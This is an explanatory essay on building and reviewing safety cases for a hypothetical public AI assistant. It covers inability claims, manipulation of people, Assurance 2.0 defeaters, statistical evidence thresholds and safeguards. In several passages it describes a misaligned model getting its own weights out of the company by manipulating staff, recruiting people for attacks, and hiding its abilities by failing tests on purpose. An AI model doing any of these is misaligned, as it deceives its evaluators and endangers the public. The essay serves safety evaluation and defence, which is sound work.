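In the replication test, a helper installed the copy using model weights that the testers had to give her. In the planned release, nobody outside the company would have the weights. The developer can fairly narrow the claim to that setting, but the claim then depends on no member of staff copying the weights out. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) gives an example of how to handle this. It splits the claim that a model won't get its own weights out of the company into one branch for cyberattacks and another for manipulating employees. The narrowed claim therefore depends on perhaps 50 people rather than the whole public.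 That is easier to manage, for example with a rule that two of them must approve any transfer.

The biology result is less reassuring than it looks. An uplift trial would show no effect, because the microbiologists did no better with the model than without it. But they still succeeded one time in twenty, and the developer's list of harms includes epidemics whether the skill comes from the model or its user.

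### Writing the objection into the argument

If the developer answers the reviewers in a letter, next year's safety team might never see it. Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases, puts the objection in the case itself. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) calls such an objection a defeater and draws it as a red oval that points to the part of the argument it challenges.

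In their example, an electrician argues that a new light is fine because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are fine. This argument needs a side-claim that there is nothing else to consider. The possibility that a part works today but fails soon is a defeater that challenges this side-claim, so the electrician has to extend the argument to cover the future.

The developer's side-claim is that biology, hacking and replication cover every route to catastrophe. The defeater would be "A microbiologist whom the model persuades needs no help with biology." Until someone resolves it, reviewers must treat the side-claim and every claim that depends on it as unsupported, even if the biology scores are reassuring.

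The developer can close the objection by showing that it is false, changing the case or the system, or accepting it as a residual doubt. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) allows the last option only when the risk, judged by both its likelihood and its worst consequences, is below the threshold for concern. This objection doesn't qualify, because a tenfold rise in attempts would mean 0.005 expected successes a year, five times the developer's limit. That calculation uses the same numbers as the earlier example of the persuaded chemists, with 10,000 capable people, one in a million of whom would make an attempt in an ordinary year.

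Running more biology tests wouldn't help either. Barrett and colleagues distinguish objections that contradict a claim, objections to the quality of the evidence, and objections to the step from the evidence to the claim. The persuasion objection is of the last kind, because even accurate biology scores don't support a conclusion about persuasion.

The finished case keeps answered objections, as *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends. When the developer releases a more persuasive model, its staff can see which evidence answered each objection and check whether that evidence still applies.

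The method records only the objections that someone thinks of, and people who build a safety case for their own product want it to succeed. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend challengers from outside the team and then from outside the company. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. A developer can also write a weak answer and mark the objection as closed. The method also isn't widely used. In a study of 19 safety practitioners, at most two named it as a way of gaining confidence in a case.

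### Choosing between the four repairs

The best repair to try first is rerunning the test with a willing, skilled person added. This reuses a test the developer already has, and it can settle whether the claim holds without anyone measuring persuasion, as it did for hacking. But if the person succeeds, the rerun can't support the claim, and the microbiologists sometimes succeeded.

A separate persuasion claim supplies the premise that the reduction argument lacks. Dassanayake and colleagues describe two ways to support one. The developer can test directly whether the model manipulates human participants in realistic scenarios, or show that the model lacks abilities that manipulation requires, such as planning, awareness of its own situation, and a grasp of what other people believe and want. The second approach resembles the reduction argument, but with abilities that a recruiter would use.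 They consider it weaker than direct testing because it also assumes that the list of abilities covers every way the model could carry out an attack. The developer also has to set the pass marks carefully, since strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. For example, a model that plans badly might still manipulate someone in a single conversation.

In July 2025 they thought the models of the time probably couldn't carry out advanced manipulation attacks. That is harder to defend now that models have out-persuaded champion debaters. A persuasion claim is probably most useful for harms like a bank run, which depend on how a model affects many people on average. Experiments with a few thousand participants can measure average effects, at least for acts that require little of people.

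Narrowing the claim is the easiest fix. It may need no new test, and whoever approves the release can see exactly what the developer has shown. However, the harm is still on the list, so something else has to cover whatever the narrower claim leaves out. Narrowing also changes the type of claim, because an inability claim is meant to hold in any realistic setting, whereas the narrowed replication claim fails as soon as someone leaks the weights. The developer should state next to the claim that it holds only while the weights haven't leaked, and give the date the one-year release ends.

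The remaining option is to give up the inability claim for that harm and rely on safeguards. Safeguards can work no matter how skilled the persuaded person is, as long as they stop the model's campaign in time. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest monitoring conversations for manipulation, controlling how the model presents information, and training people to resist, but their proposals are for a company's own staff. A developer can't train every microbiologist who uses a public assistant, so it would have to depend mostly on monitoring and on limits to what the model can do, such as blocking it from contacting people first. These safeguards aren't available for a model that anyone can download.

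A developer that drops its inability claim might argue instead that its model wouldn't recruit anyone. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) advised against resting a safety case mainly on arguments of this kind, because there was little agreement on how to make a strong one. It said they could still add support to a case built on inability or control.

### How much evidence a persuasion claim would need

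For the epidemic, the developer can calculate what a persuasion claim would have to show. In N × a × s (capable people, times the chance that each makes an attempt in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds), N is 10,000 and s is 0.05. The limit is 0.001, so

a < 0.001 ÷ (10,000 × 0.05) = 0.000002

or two in a million. This covers all attempts, including those that would have happened without the model.

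To show that a rate is this low, the developer could use a rule from drug safety. If none of n participants has the event, the upper end of the 95% interval for its probability is 3/n, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains. The 3 comes from the chance of seeing no events, which is (1 − a)^n, or roughly e^(−an). That falls to 5% when an is about 3. For a limit of two in a million, the developer needs

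n = 3 ÷ 0.000002 = 1,500,000

people, with no attempt by any of them in a year. This is 150 times the number of capable microbiologists in the example. The researchers in *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, considered 1,250 patients feasible within two years. If none of them had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 in 1,000, which is 1,200 times the limit here.

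Even a harmless model would probably fail this test. If one person in a million would make an attempt regardless of the model, there is about a 78% chance of at least one attempt in a group of 1.5 million. Ethics rules would also forbid the experiment.

A feasible experiment would leave a huge gap. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest, as an example of a threshold, 99% confidence that a model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each manipulation task. About 4,600 attempts with no success would show this. But if 0.1% of the 10,000 microbiologists made an attempt each year, the expected number of successful attacks would be 0.5 a year, 500 times the limit. (Their example was for the employees of an AI company, who are far fewer.)

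Aircraft makers have a similar problem. They need catastrophic failures to happen no more than about once in a billion flying hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that testing alone would take around 115,000 years to show this. Engineers therefore start with good reasons to believe that the software has no critical faults. If they are 95% confident of that, a period of testing without failures lets them expect about ten times as many further hours without a critical failure. Without that prior confidence, the same period gives only about a 50% chance of an equally long period without failures. Engineers can be this confident because they understand almost completely how the system works. Nobody understands a large language model that well, let alone the people who talk to it.

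The developer therefore needs evidence about something other than willingness. If it could show only that *a* is below 0.1%, it would also need to show that *s* is below one in 10,000 or that the model could reach fewer than 20 capable people. A physical barrier might make *s* that low, for example if every route to the weapon required material that only a few guarded laboratories hold. A specialist tool for one company might reach fewer than 20 such people. But this developer's model is a free public assistant, and microbiologists succeed one time in twenty, so the developer can meet neither condition and has to give up the inability claim for the epidemic.

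Safeguards are easier to test because the test takes tens or hundreds of simulated recruitment campaigns, whereas a test with 1.5 million people isn't possible. If the model would raise attempts tenfold, the safeguards have to stop about 89% of the extra attempts to keep the total within the limit. Testers could show this with 95% confidence if the safeguards stopped all of 26 simulated campaigns. If the model would raise attempts a hundredfold, the safeguards have to stop 99%, and showing that takes about 300 campaigns. These results depend on how realistic the simulations are, and the developer still has to assume how much the model would raise attempts.

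### Signs of a bad repair

A reviewer should check what the developer means by "persuasion" in the new claim. If the evidence is a shift in opinion on a questionnaire, the claim should be about opinions. Barrett and colleagues include in their checklist the mistake of giving a key term one meaning near the top of the argument and another further down. In the taxonomy of Dassanayake and colleagues, manipulation also includes bribes, threats and lies, so a developer who has tested only honest argument has left out most kinds of manipulation in the taxonomy.

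Tests with novices alone are another bad sign, and a large sample can hide the problem. The rule of three also applies to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If a study has 5,000 participants, only 50 of them microbiologists, and no events occur, the upper limit on the event rate is 0.06% for the whole sample but 6% for microbiologists.

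Some developers may repair one claim and then cite it for every harm, but each harm needs its own row in the table. In the invented case, the developer could truthfully write that it had tested its model with human help and that the model still failed. But that test covered only hacking, where the help was a login and an approval. It isn't evidence about whether the model could get help from a microbiologist or cause a bank run.

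The hardest sign to spot is a claim about misalignment that rests on evidence about misuse. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), many inability arguments about misuse also work for misalignment, but a misaligned model has a reason to hide its abilities during tests. This is particularly relevant to persuasion, because a model that fools its testers about its ability to manipulate people is already manipulating people. One way to detect hiding, described by Dassanayake and colleagues, is to add random noise to the model's weights and repeat the test. A model that lacks the ability should get gradually worse, while a model that is hiding it often improves at first, because the noise disrupts the hiding. If the score improves, the developer should also recheck the biology, hacking and replication results, since the model may have failed those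 tests on purpose too.
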